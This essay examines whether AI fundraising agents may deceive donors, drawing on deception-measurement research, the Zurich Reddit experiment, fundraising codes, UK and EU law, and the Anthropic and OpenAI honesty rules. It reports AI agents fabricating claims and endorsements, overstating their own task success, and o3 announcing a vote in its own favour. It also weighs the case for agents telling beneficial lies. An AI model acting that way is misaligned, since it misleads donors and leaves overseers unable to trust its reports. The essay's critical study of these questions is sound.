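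The paper's own charity example also scores 0.25. In that version, the charity has no passionate team and has not yet helped 100 children, and the worker avoids both subjects. Abdulhai and colleagues present this as deception by omission. But the donor already believed otherwise on both points before the conversation began, so those false beliefs add nothing to the score. The score rose because, according to the AI model that estimates beliefs, the donor also ended up with two other false beliefs, that overheads were high and that there would be no kitchen. Neither would make her more generous, and the kitchen was the main subject of the conversation. The measure can therefore miss a speaker who deliberately sustains a listener's false belief, and the belief estimates can be unreliable.

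Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the alternative measures, including a count of false statements (0.61).

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models and report that the models deceived in about 26 per cent of turns even when their goals were benign. That figure matches the average of a simpler measure, in which an AI judge labels each statement as deceptive or not. The four tasks were charity fundraising, selling a house, giving nutrition advice and bargaining. In the charity task the judge flagged only 17 per cent of turns, but average belief misalignment was the highest of the four, at 0.51. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so 0.51 doesn't mean that donors were wrong about half the facts, or even that they ended up more mistaken than they began.

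When the researchers ordered the charity workers to get the full $2 "at all costs", five of the eight models misled donors less than when told to inform them accurately. Instructions to be honest while seeking donations raised the score for four models and lowered it for three. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between conversations. A charity therefore can't assume that adding "be honest" to an agent's instructions will keep its donors well informed.

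Training worked better. When the researchers rewarded a model for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of a similar model. This was in the house-selling task, and nobody knows whether the training would carry over to charity appeals. The trained model also did its job less well, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the standard model. A milder method, which trained a model on a filtered set of conversations, lowered misalignment to 0.25 with a job score of 0.52. An honest agent may therefore lose little or no job performance, depending on how developers train it.

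All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer research is mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models in eight kinds of customer service and found that they differed greatly in how readily they deceived when given an incentive. This readiness was distinct from a model's ability to deceive on request. The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often a model lied but a large effect on whether the lie worked. If fundraising is similar, a charity's most loyal supporters would hear about as many lies as anyone else but believe more of them.

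*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models given moral dilemmas recommended honesty more often when they reasoned before answering, and more often still when they reasoned for longer. Deceptive answers were also less stable, and small changes could turn them into honest ones. But recommending honesty in a dilemma is easier than noticing, 40 emails into a campaign, that the claim "validated" was never true.

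### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Nobody told the agents in the Village to make things up, but researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately used AI to deceive people, and defended the deception by citing its benefit to society. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. In some, the AI posed as a male survivor of rape, a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

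The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, since malicious groups could use the same methods to influence elections. They said one of them had read every comment before it went up. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

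The defence has the same structure as the argument for Amina and raises the same question about honest alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a copy of the forum's old discussions, without posting anything. Other researchers have since recruited thousands of paid volunteers for persuasion experiments. Volunteers may behave differently from people who think they are arguing with a stranger, so the Zurich team could have learned something extra by deceiving people. But it would have had to show that this extra knowledge justified deceiving people who had come to the forum for a sincere argument, some of whom may have been survivors themselves.

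The researchers also misled the AI. In one prompt, they falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about the ethics. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to let AI agents deceive for good causes, because an agent usually learns about the cause from the person instructing it. A swindler could tell an agent that he runs a malaria charity, and an agent willing to invent a patient like Amina for a real charity would do the same for him. An agent that refuses to invent patients for anyone is harder to exploit.

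### The case for trusting an agent more than a person

Some reasons not to trust people with beneficial lies apply only to people. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that humans evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group while serving themselves. A revolutionary may think he is seizing power for the people, then behave like the ruler he replaced. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, describes this as "We are running on corrupted hardware". People who know this about themselves have a consequentialist reason to follow the rule that good ends do not justify harmful means, even when a particular case looks like an exception.

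An AI with no such tendency would not need the rule for that reason. Yudkowsky accepts that, among AIs that power could not corrupt, it might be right for an AI to kill one innocent person to save five others, though he refuses to apply this to himself. Inventing a four-year-old is a much smaller wrong than killing. If the AI's forecasts were also good, it would come close to Hare's archangel, who can safely work out each case from scratch.

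A defender of Amina can add that an agent earns no salary, wants no promotion and won't be embarrassed in front of the trustees. It can also read every case file and test its predictions against the results of thousands of emails.

Yudkowsky was writing about a hypothetical AI whose makers had built it without this flaw. Today's models learn from text written by humans, and developers then reward them for doing tasks well. If testers reward a model for reporting success, and can't always tell whether it succeeded, training can favour a model that overrates its own work, much as evolution favoured people who overrated their own motives. Yudkowsky's description of humans fits the emails about Heifer rather well, because the agents set out to help poor people and ended up promoting their own tool with claims that made it look successful.

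They also misjudged their work when there was no one to persuade. Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched a single tile. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 tests after doing a fraction of them. An agent like this could overestimate how much good Amina would do even without a salary at stake.

Even an unbiased forecaster would tend to overestimate the value of the lie it chose. Suppose an agent considers 100 possible lies, none of which would help or harm the charity, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of £5,000. On average, the most promising lie will appear to gain the charity about £12,500. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the agent considers more options. An agent can correct for it if it knows how large its errors are. It can measure its errors about donations, but it will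 have seen too few lies exposed to measure its errors about the risk of getting caught.

A large enough system could in principle collect that evidence too, but it would have to deceive a great many donors to do so. Even 200 deceptive campaigns would be too few to reliably distinguish a 1 per cent risk of exposure from a 1.6 per cent risk, the break-even point in the earlier example. The expected number of exposures would be two in the first case and about three in the second.

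### One policy, many campaigns

A human fundraiser who invents a patient risks exposure once, whereas copies of an AI agent may take the same risk hundreds of times. Suppose 200 charities use copies of one agent, each copy tells a similar lie, and each campaign has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure. The chance that all 200 lies stay secret is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 87 per cent.

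Whether this matters depends on how much an exposure costs. Each lie in the earlier example gained £8,000, so 200 lies would gain £1.6 million. The table shows three possible costs of an exposure.

| What happens after an exposure | Expected loss | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Each exposed charity loses £500,000 and the others lose nothing | £1.0 million | Gain of £0.6 million |
| The first exposure costs £500,000 in total, and later ones cost nothing | £0.43 million | Gain of about £1.2 million |
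| The first exposure costs all 200 charities £500,000 each | £86.6 million | Loss of £85 million |

If exposure causes a single loss of £500,000, running more campaigns favours deception, because the gains keep growing while the loss stays fixed. Beyond 62 campaigns, the lies would pay even if exposure were certain. But if distrust spreads to every copy of the agent, deception at scale becomes disastrous. Even limited distrust would be enough to make the lies stop paying, since the first exposure would only have to cost the 200 charities an average of about £9,200 each, less than 2 per cent of the original £500,000.

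Some evidence suggests that distrust of one AI spreads to others. For *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 684 Americans to read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. People who read this about the AI thought worse of AIs in general, but those who read it about the human didn't think worse of humans in general.

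The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of humans, because readers know too many people to judge them all by one. An earlier experiment with 720 people compared chatbots with a narrower group, human assistants, and found that one member's misconduct damaged the group's reputation about as much in both cases. A scandal at one charity might likewise harm other charities as much as an AI scandal harms other AIs. The experiments also tested reactions to sabotage rather than lying, and measured opinions rather than donations. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, in which people generalised from an AI's mistakes to other AIs more than from a human's mistakes to other humans.

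Donors might not know that two charities use the same model, which would limit the damage. But after one exposure, a journalist could ask every other charity that used the model whether it had deceived donors too. Copies of a model may also invent similar patients, with similar names and journeys to the clinic, so finding one could make the rest easy to find. The exposures would then not be independent, and the chance of getting through all 200 campaigns unnoticed would be higher than 13 per cent, but a discovery would expose many charities at once.

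Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. If 200 human fundraisers each estimate the risk of exposure, some will overestimate it and refuse to lie. If one model puts the risk at 1 per cent when it is 3 per cent, all 200 copies will lie, and the chance of at least one exposure will be 99.8 per cent. Errors can also spread between different models. In 2025 the Village's o3 mistakenly reported that it had a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted the claim, and the group lost more than eight hours.

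In Sidgwick's example, a bridge that can carry a lone traveller would break under a marching army. An agent with many copies has to decide as though it were the army. Someone defending the agent's lie could limit it to a single charity, but would then have to explain why copies raising money for equally sick children should not lie too.

### Who answers for the lie

When the Zurich experiment came to light, people could question the researchers, and their university could warn them. By contrast, no human had approved or read Opus 4.1's sentence saying that Heifer was deploying its tool globally. AI Digest took responsibility by publishing the emails and changing the agents' instructions. A charity that depends on donations would have less reason to check its agent's emails for lies, particularly if income were rising.

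Donors cannot check an AI agent's claims themselves. In the persuasion contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12. They conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

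An AI agent is in one respect easier to hold to account than a person, because investigators can search a record of its reasoning. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 stated intentions to fabricate. Nobody could search Barnardo's thoughts for his decision to call a girl a waif. But such a search misses false claims that agents make without stating an intention to fabricate, and the emails about Heifer contained dozens of these.

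Developers also can't be sure what an agent values. Suppose one agent lies to donors because it cares about sick children, and another because training has taught it to increase whatever number its operators measure. Their emails about Amina would be identical. People could ask the agents about their values, but an agent that accepts lying for a good cause might think keeping its job is a good cause, and lie about its values too. Honesty therefore helps an agent's supervisors as well as donors, because it lets the supervisors find out whether the agent's other values are good.

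The Village gives little reason to expect that an agent that deceives donors would stay fully honest with the charity. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up an Instagram page for its online shop, and a follower had to point out that it had done neither. When viewers encouraged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge of a project, o3 announced results in its own favour without checking them, although nine of the 13 votes were against it.

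### Whether AI agents should meet a stricter standard

Owain Evans and colleagues argued in *Truthful AI* (2021) that society should develop more precise standards of truthfulness for AI than it has for people, and raise them over time. Social norms and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation govern what people say, but many of these depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to determine for an AI. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this.

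This standard avoids the puzzle about doublethink because it doesn't depend on whether Opus 4.1 meant to lie. Opus 4.1 had Heifer's rejection in its memory, so it could have recognised that "deploying globally" was false. The standard also covers any sentence that presents Amina as a real patient. But it applies only to statements, so it wouldn't cover the charity worker who never mentions overheads. To catch that, a charity would need something like belief misalignment, perhaps measured by asking a sample of donors what they think their money will do.

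Evans and colleagues also had practical reasons for treating AI differently. Institutions can test an AI system before and after its release, and developers can train it to be truthful, but nobody can do this to every fundraiser in the country. They expected AI systems to produce far more speech over the following decades, so early standards would set important precedents. They also acknowledged that whoever judges truthfulness could use that power for censorship or propaganda. Most fundraising disputes would be less sinister. For example, experts can reasonably disagree about whether £4,000 saves a life, so a judge should ask whether the agent had good evidence for the figure, not whether it is exactly right.

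Other philosophers have defended machines that deceive. In *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued that social robots will sometimes need to deceive people, because so much ordinary politeness depends on it. They thought we should judge speakers by their ulterior motives, not by whether their words are true. By that standard, a care robot does nothing terrible if it tells a nervous patient she looks well today in order to reassure her.

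Their argument is persuasive for small courtesies, which most people expect and which are meant to benefit the listener. It is harder to extend to fundraising, because the speaker's motive is the thing donors are least able to check. If an agent's good motive excuses a false story, donors have no way to tell which false stories are excused.

A lie that protects someone is a harder case for a strict standard. Suppose a violent man asks a women's refuge's AI agent whether his wife is staying there. Unlike Kant's householder, who could not avoid answering, the agent can refuse. Refusing only when the answer is yes might give her away, but if every copy of the agent always refuses such questions, he learns nothing from the refusal. In this case, having all copies follow the same policy makes honesty easier.

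That solution doesn't help when somebody needs money tonight. An agent trying to pay for the children's medicine before the shipment turns back could send true appeals and call the charity's director, who could decide whether to lie and answer for it later. If nobody answers, people may die because the agent kept to a strict standard of honesty. Supporters of the standard have to accept this. Their argument is that such emergencies are rare, while an agent that believes it may lie in an emergency will be deciding what counts as one in every campaign it runs.

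## The rules that fundraisers and AI developers adopted

Charities had to decide how far to trust one another with well-meant lies long before AI developers did. Their codes of practice forbid misleading people, whatever the money is for, rather than leaving fundraisers to work out whether a particular deception would do more good than harm. The codes mostly allow a charity to alter a story or hire an actor if it tells the audience. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written honesty rules for their models, which resemble the fundraising codes but don't protect quite the same people.

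### From "Merchants of Misery" to the Dóchas code

The arbitrators who condemned Barnardo's photographs in 1877 ruled only on his homes. European aid agencies did not agree on a common code for images until 1989, and the dispute that led to it was mainly about genuine photographs.

In June 1981 the magazine New Internationalist published "Merchants of Misery", in which Jørgen Lissner, a Danish aid worker, attacked charities for raising money with pictures of starving Black children. He called the practice "social pornography". According to the magazine's later summary, he argued that the pictures stripped children of their dignity and showed them as helpless objects with no social or historical background. Lissner also saw a double standard, because fundraisers already considered such pictures unacceptable in appeals for children in their own countries.

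Lissner's argument applies to accurate pictures too. He would object to what the charity had done to the child even if the child really was starving and the donor understood exactly what the money would buy.

The other side's best evidence soon came from the Ethiopian famine. In October 1984 the BBC broadcast film of starving people at Korem, in the north of the country, and viewers responded on a huge scale. Musicians recorded a charity single, and in July 1985 they staged the Live Aid concerts, which raised tens of millions of pounds. A fundraiser could reasonably doubt that pictures of farmers at work would have prompted the same response.

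But film of starving people explained little about why they were starving. Ethiopia's government was fighting rebels in the north, and the war helped to turn a drought into a famine. Viewers could easily conclude that drought alone had caused the famine and that people needed only food. In 2002 the British volunteering charity VSO reported in *The Live Aid Legacy* that 80 per cent of the British public strongly associated the developing world with famine, disaster and Western aid. The survey can't separate the effect of charity appeals from that of television news. Still, it suggests that a ban on lying would not be enough, because accurate pictures can together give people a false idea of a continent even if no charity means to mislead anyone.

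The 1989 code dealt with more than falsehood. It also told agencies to avoid "pathetic images" and "images which fuel prejudice". In 2007 Dóchas, the Irish association of aid organisations, produced a new code, which its European counterpart CONCORD adopted. *The Dóchas code of conduct on images and messages* (Burnett, 2019) sets out the new code's principles, which begin with "Respect for the dignity of the people concerned". Signatories should truthfully "represent any image or depicted situation", including its wider context, and should use images and case studies with the "full understanding, participation and permission of the subjects", or of a child's parent or guardian.

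These commitments are weaker than they look because signatories promise only to "strive" to meet them where that is practical and reasonable. The code does let members of the public complain, first to the charity and then to Dóchas if they get no satisfactory answer.

Burnett, a British fundraiser, explains the need for such a code with two stories from his career. When he worked for ActionAid, the charity advertised for people to sponsor individual children and tested which child's picture attracted more sponsors. A colleague noticed that the photograph captioned as Mbazimutima, an eight-year-old from Burundi, showed a different child. The newspaper and the advertising agency wanted Burnett to approve the page quickly, and no reader would have known about the mistake. He and his colleagues corrected it anyway because they thought Mbazimutima had a right to see his name under his own face.

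Burnett handled another picture less well. An advertising agency wanted to put a photograph of a naked boy from Kerala on a national poster, and a retoucher blurred the image so that he looked like a girl. Burnett opposed using the picture but let himself be persuaded, and he still regrets it. Most donors would probably have given just as much to help a boy, so a fundraiser who thought only about donors would see little wrong with the change. A rule against misleading donors does not protect the boy, but the rules on consent do.

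### What British charities may change

Bond's *Putting the people in the pictures first* (2019) applies these general principles to taking and using pictures. It calls informed consent "the cornerstone of ethical content gathering and use". Staff must explain what the picture is for in a language the person understands, show examples of finished appeals, and make clear that refusing will not affect the help anyone receives. They should also warn people that neighbours, relatives or employers might see the result. A signed form is not enough, which matters because some people in the Save the Children study did not remember signing theirs.

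Bond accepts that most photographs and films are "to some extent staged", but the staging must reproduce the person's real circumstances. For example, if a visually impaired child normally walks holding a parent's hand, the photographer must not show the child walking alone. Staff must not crop, colour or otherwise edit a picture so that it "enhances the perception of poverty or abandonment". Under these rules, a photographer could ask the eldest Holder girl to move into better light, but could not take away her shoes.

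A charity may use models or actors if it makes this clear to the audience. Burnett thinks the public readily understands that British children's charities use models to protect the real children, and he considers their appeals no less effective. Bond, however, tells its members not to create composite stories at all, because merging several people's stories into one "can dehumanise the individual contributors". Telling donors that a story is a composite would not remove this objection, which concerns the contributors rather than what donors believe.

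The rules that cover British fundraising as a whole are stricter about donors. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, fundraising "must not mislead existing or potential donors". A charity can break this rule by leaving out information, giving inaccurate or unclear information, or exaggerating. It also needs appropriate evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally, even if it only implies the claim.

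An email that invites donors to pay for Amina's treatment would break several of these rules. It would break one even if Amina were real, because a charity must not say that a donation will help a particular child if it may spend the money on something else. The false matching offer would also break the rules, since the charity could have no evidence that each gift brings in another. The rule on leaving out information covers more than the definition of deception used here, because a charity can break it through carelessness and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead.

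The code is more flexible about case studies. Charities must be able to show that theirs are "representative of real situations", and must make it clear if they have changed any details. Barnardo's secretary could not have relied on the word "representative" alone, because the code requires evidence and disclosure. Even if clearly labelled, the composite mother with three misfortunes could break the code if the charity had no evidence that her story was representative.

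It is less clear whether the code allows a wholly invented patient. The previous code, in the Fundraising Regulator's *Fundraising communications and advertisements*, expressly allowed case studies inspired by real examples if the charity made this clear and could prove that they were representative. The current code doesn't mention them, but its general wording seems broad enough to allow them. So the agent could probably present Amina openly as an invented example if the clinics' records supported the details, but it could not present her as a real child, however many lives the extra money would save.

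### Why the codes do not weigh each lie

Sunrise Cambodia's chief executive defended its advertisements by pointing to the donations they brought in. That would not be a defence under the UK code. The regulator leaves many decisions to charities' judgement. For example, it expects thorough checks on an unexpected gift of cryptocurrency but often none on a small cash gift. The ban on misleading donors does not vary with the circumstances in this way.

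Rule consequentialism would explain this well. The code requires fundraisers to take reasonable steps to reflect "positively on fundraising in general", and forbids them from persuading donors to switch from one charity to another. A fundraiser who cares only about one charity's income has no reason to follow either rule. Both rules make sense if the aim is to stop each charity from gaining at the others' expense, which is the problem of trust spillover.

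Respect for donors would explain other parts of the code more directly. Fundraisers must treat people fairly "so that they can make an informed decision", and must not take advantage of a donor's mistake. Suppose a wealthy woman means to give £20, types £200 and never notices. The charity could buy a lot of medicine with the extra £180, and it would lose no one's trust by keeping quiet. A consequentialist can still defend the rule, because donors feel safer if they know that charities follow it. A Kantian can defend it without appealing to its effects, because the extra money is hers and she did not choose to give it.

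Charities also have a selfish reason to adopt codes, since trustees have to consider their organisation's reputation. In *Imaging Humanitarianism* (2008), the geographer Kate Manzo argues that codes of conduct also help aid organisations build a shared identity, as their pictures of children do. By signing a code, an organisation shows the public and its own staff that it is humanitarian. A picture of a lone child does this too, by appealing to a common humanity, but it can also repeat the colonial idea that poorer countries are like helpless children who need a parent.

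Manzo's argument helps to explain how an organisation can sign a code against such pictures and continue to publish them, because both the code and the pictures present it as humanitarian. The organisation may still have signed the code sincerely. Fundraisers may refuse to lie partly because they want to see themselves as honest, and their donors still benefit.

The lack of an exception for secret lies doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because even a charity that cared only about its reputation would not publish such an exception where donors could read it. What fundraisers do in private is better evidence. Burnett's team corrected Mbazimutima's picture even though no reader could have caught them, which concern for reputation doesn't explain well. This is only one story, told by the man who made the right decision, although he also tells one that reflects badly on him.

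The explanations lead to different rules for composites. Someone concerned only with donors' consent can accept a clearly labelled composite, as the UK code seems to. Bond rejects even labelled composites, for the sake of the people whose stories the charity has merged. An AI agent that followed only one of these codes could therefore wrong people whom the other protects.

### Whether charities follow their codes

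The ban on degrading pictures did not end their use. New Internationalist complains that many agencies went back to using the starving child as a stock image to increase their income. Someone filed a formal complaint against Save the Children over a television advertisement that showed several emaciated children. Partos, the association of Dutch aid organisations, heard the complaint and took no action. Its committee noted that organisations were encouraged to follow the European code but were not obliged to.

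The complaint was about dignity, so it does not show that charities also ignore the rules on truth. Those rules are easier to apply, because people can check whether a caption is accurate but may disagree about whether a picture is degrading. The Fundraising Regulator's *Fundraising communications and advertising* reflects this difficulty by allowing shocking pictures, but it forbids charities to use them "merely to attract attention" and advises a warning.

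The UK code is not legally binding either, but a regulator can investigate charities under it, including those that never registered with the regulator. It usually publishes its findings when it finds a breach, and it can tell a registered charity to stop using its badge. According to Withers' *Community Interest Company committed breaches of Code of Fundraising Practice, Regulator find*, one investigation concluded that the organisation We R Blighty had used materials likely to mislead the public. Such findings are rare. The law firm Stone King (2026) counted eight published investigation summaries in all of 2025, and four in February 2026 alone.

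The small number of cases could mean that charities are honest or that nobody catches the dishonest ones. Investigations often start with a complaint, and a donor who believes Amina is real has no reason to complain. The regulator also monitors fundraising on its own initiative, but it cannot check every appeal against records like those of a clinic in Nigeria.

Undisclosed AI images are better evidence of non-compliance, because some charities admit to using them. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports on the survey in which over half of those using AI images did not label them. Of all respondents, 76 per cent agreed that authentic content builds donors' trust. The most common reason they gave for using AI images was to protect the privacy of the people they help.

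Bracegirdle, who founded The Saltways, was most shocked that staff did not think of editing a photograph with AI as using AI. They used it to extend the edges of pictures, change the lighting and remove backgrounds. Some of these changes are harmless, but removing the background could make a girl in a busy schoolyard look alone, and Bond tells its members to avoid images of lone children. She may also have agreed to the original photograph but not to the edited one.

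In *IA et collecte de fonds*, the Belgian consultant Hensmans (2026) proposes rules for aid organisations that would forbid AI-generated images of vulnerable people, even to protect someone's identity. He recommends blurring the face, photographing an object or place, or using an obvious drawing instead. He considers a synthetic victim's face a false document presented with the authority of testimony. That argument is persuasive for an unlabelled portrait, but the ban seems too strict for an openly AI-made project like the "Gallery of Hope".

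### The AI guidance and the National Trust's advertisements

The Fundraising Regulator published its advice on AI in December 2025, according to Civil Society's *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid ‘bad actor’ fears* (2025). The regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* makes charities responsible for any AI output they use, including output from outside fundraisers. Charities should assess the risks before using a tool, involve their trustees and publish a policy on AI. They should tell donors more when the risk of misleading them is greater. A published policy may be enough if AI only helps to plan a campaign, but a realistic portrait of an invented child would need its own label.

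In the guidance, the regulator also asks charities to have a person check AI content for accuracy, fairness and legality before using it. This is difficult when an agent writes a different email to each of 100,000 people. At one minute per email, one checker working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks. Chatbots and similar tools answer people without immediate human oversight, so the regulator asks charities to monitor and audit them instead.

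A charity could likewise check a random sample of its agent's emails. If 1 per cent of the emails contained an invented claim, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one email in 10,000 contained one, the chance would be about 3 per cent. To recognise an invention, the checker would also have to compare each story with the patient's file. It would be safer to let the agent choose only from stories that a person has already checked, although it would then be less able to adapt.

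In October 2026, the National Trust, a British charity that looks after historic buildings and countryside, found that AI had generated advertisements in its name without anyone at the charity asking for them. Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026) reported that the advertisements appeared on TikTok and invited people to become members. The charity blamed an automated TikTok feature and paused all its advertising there while it investigated.

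The experts quoted by Civil Society criticised the advertisements' style and AI's environmental impact, not any false claim. One was puzzled because the charity has thousands of good photographs of real places. Another said head office had told staff who run the charity's local accounts that AI was banned. If so, the ban failed because it covered only what staff did, while the software added material automatically. Harri Brown, who runs a TikTok agency, advised other organisations to turn off a setting called "auto-add newly generated assets during delivery".

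Suppose the same feature had produced a picture of a sick child for a malaria charity. Donors would have believed the child was a real patient, even though nobody at the charity intended to deceive them and software following a default setting may not intend anything. The UK code would still apply, because it does not require intent.

Winyard, the regulator's director of policy, explained its position in *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising* two weeks after the incident, which he didn't mention. He wrote that a charity can't assume it is no longer responsible because a supplier provides or operates the AI tool. This gives donors someone to blame and charities a reason to check their settings. But it is hard on small charities, which may have no practical way to inspect what a large platform's software is doing.

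The regulator has less control over the companies that could fix the problem for everyone. Winyard acknowledges in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance* that the regulator may not regulate the AI advisers who influence charities, and can only encourage them to follow its guidance. It has even less control over the company that designed the advertising feature or trained the model.

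### What the law requires

Fundraisers who break a voluntary code may also break the law, though the law usually requires more proof. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered a case against fundraisers who kept 85 per cent of what they raised for VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans. Illinois alleged that they had told donors that a large share of the money would go to veterans. One donor reported hearing that the share was at least 90 per cent.

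The court ruled unanimously that the state could sue the fundraisers for fraud despite the right to free speech, but that fundraisers do not commit fraud just by failing to say, without being asked, how much they keep. The state has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that they knowingly made a false statement about something important to donors, intended to mislead them, and succeeded. These conditions are close to the four questions about an appeal drawn from Barnardo's case.

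An unlabelled appeal for Amina's treatment could meet all of them if a person wrote it. If an agent invented her and nobody at the charity read the email, a court would have to decide whose knowledge and intention counted. Under the UK code, the charity would be responsible without anyone having to settle that question.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on intention. Article 5 has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, and that cause or are likely to cause them significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. But a donor who loses £20 to a false story has probably not suffered significant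 harm, so Article 5 is unlikely to cover Amina. It could cover an agent that persuaded a confused pensioner to give away her savings.

Article 50 is more relevant, and its duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Organisations that use AI must disclose deep fakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Developers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label deep fakes made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according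 to Faegre Drinker (2026).

How the Act applies to Amina is open to argument. It defines a deep fake as content made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A charity could argue that her picture resembles no existing person, but someone enforcing the Act could answer that it appears to show a real clinic and a real event. A private email asking for money may not count as text that informs the public, so the charity might have to label her picture but not her story. The UK code doesn't have this gap, because it covers anything that misleads donors.

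### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Unlike fundraising regulators, AI developers can train the fundraiser. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". The rule covers white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, and false impressions that Claude creates with true statements or selective framing. It therefore covers both the palter about the $10,000 pledge and Amina.

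The constitution also restricts manipulation. Claude may influence people with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude could therefore tell a sad, true story about malaria, but could not write an email implying that anyone who closes it has killed a child. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Bok's publicity test, except that Claude applies it alone.

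OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the December 2025 version, the assistant should by default not mislead the user, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. The Model Spec, too, forbids white lies. The assistant must also not steer users towards an agenda of its own by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts.

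Both companies let their models say false things in some contexts. Anthropic's rule applies to sincere assertions, so Claude can write fiction, argue one side of a debate or play a character the user has asked for. OpenAI lets developers give the assistant a persona and lets users set up games in which it says untrue things. Both companies also let a model keep some information confidential. These exceptions resemble the ones the fundraising codes make for actors and altered case studies, because the audience usually knows that it isn't getting the literal or full truth.

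The exceptions are harder to apply when the person who asks for a text is not the person who reads it. If a charity's manager asks Claude for a story about an imaginary patient, Claude deceives nobody by writing one. The manager can then label it as fiction or pass it off as true. Anthropic treats such requests mainly as a question of harm, not of Claude's own honesty. But if Claude emails the story to donors itself, it is dealing with them directly and may not let them think the patient is real. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also expects it to behave like a conscientious professional, who would not deceive third parties on an employer's behalf.

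OpenAI's rule on lying protects the user, but a donor who receives an email is usually not the user. Donors have to rely on other parts of the Model Spec, such as the rule against helping with illegal activity. That rule should stop an agent from inventing a patient to obtain money, since this could be fraud. It is less clear that the rule would stop an agent from exaggerating how close an appeal was to its target. Under the UK code, a charity could not let its agent do either.

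The two companies also take different approaches to lying for a good cause. Anthropic wants Claude to care about doing good, but if Claude's reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, such as opposition to lying, that should suggest to Claude that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. OpenAI instead limits the assistant's goals. It does not want the assistant to act for humanity's benefit unless someone has explicitly told it to. An agent told to raise money for malaria medicine has such an instruction, so its limits have to come from the rules on how it may pursue that goal.

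Anthropic's stated reasons are partly consequentialist. It considers honesty central to cooperation and to ethics generally, and thinks people will need to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. It also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. OpenAI puts more emphasis on letting people reach their own conclusions, which is closer to Korsgaard's objection that a lie treats someone's reason as a tool. The fundraising codes give both kinds of reason.

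Isaac and Bridewell's defence of polite robots implies that both companies are too strict about white lies, such as a care robot's reassurance to a nervous patient. Anthropic answers that Claude can choose what to emphasise and how to put it kindly, without saying anything false. This will usually work, but sometimes the patient will ask a direct question and notice that the robot has avoided it. Anthropic also does not make honesty one of the few rules Claude must never break, although it wants honesty to come close to being one. That leaves a little room to lie in an emergency, such as the shipment of medicine that will turn back tonight, so an agent could also persuade itself that it faces such an emergency.

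Others may think the rules too loose. The rules mainly cover what a model tries to make people believe, so an agent that does not notice it is exaggerating could break them without deciding to. Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood would deal with this better, because it depends on what the system could have recognised. Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. GPT-5 made up endorsements in the AI Village in 2025, after OpenAI had published a rule against lying, and the people who received its emails were not its users.

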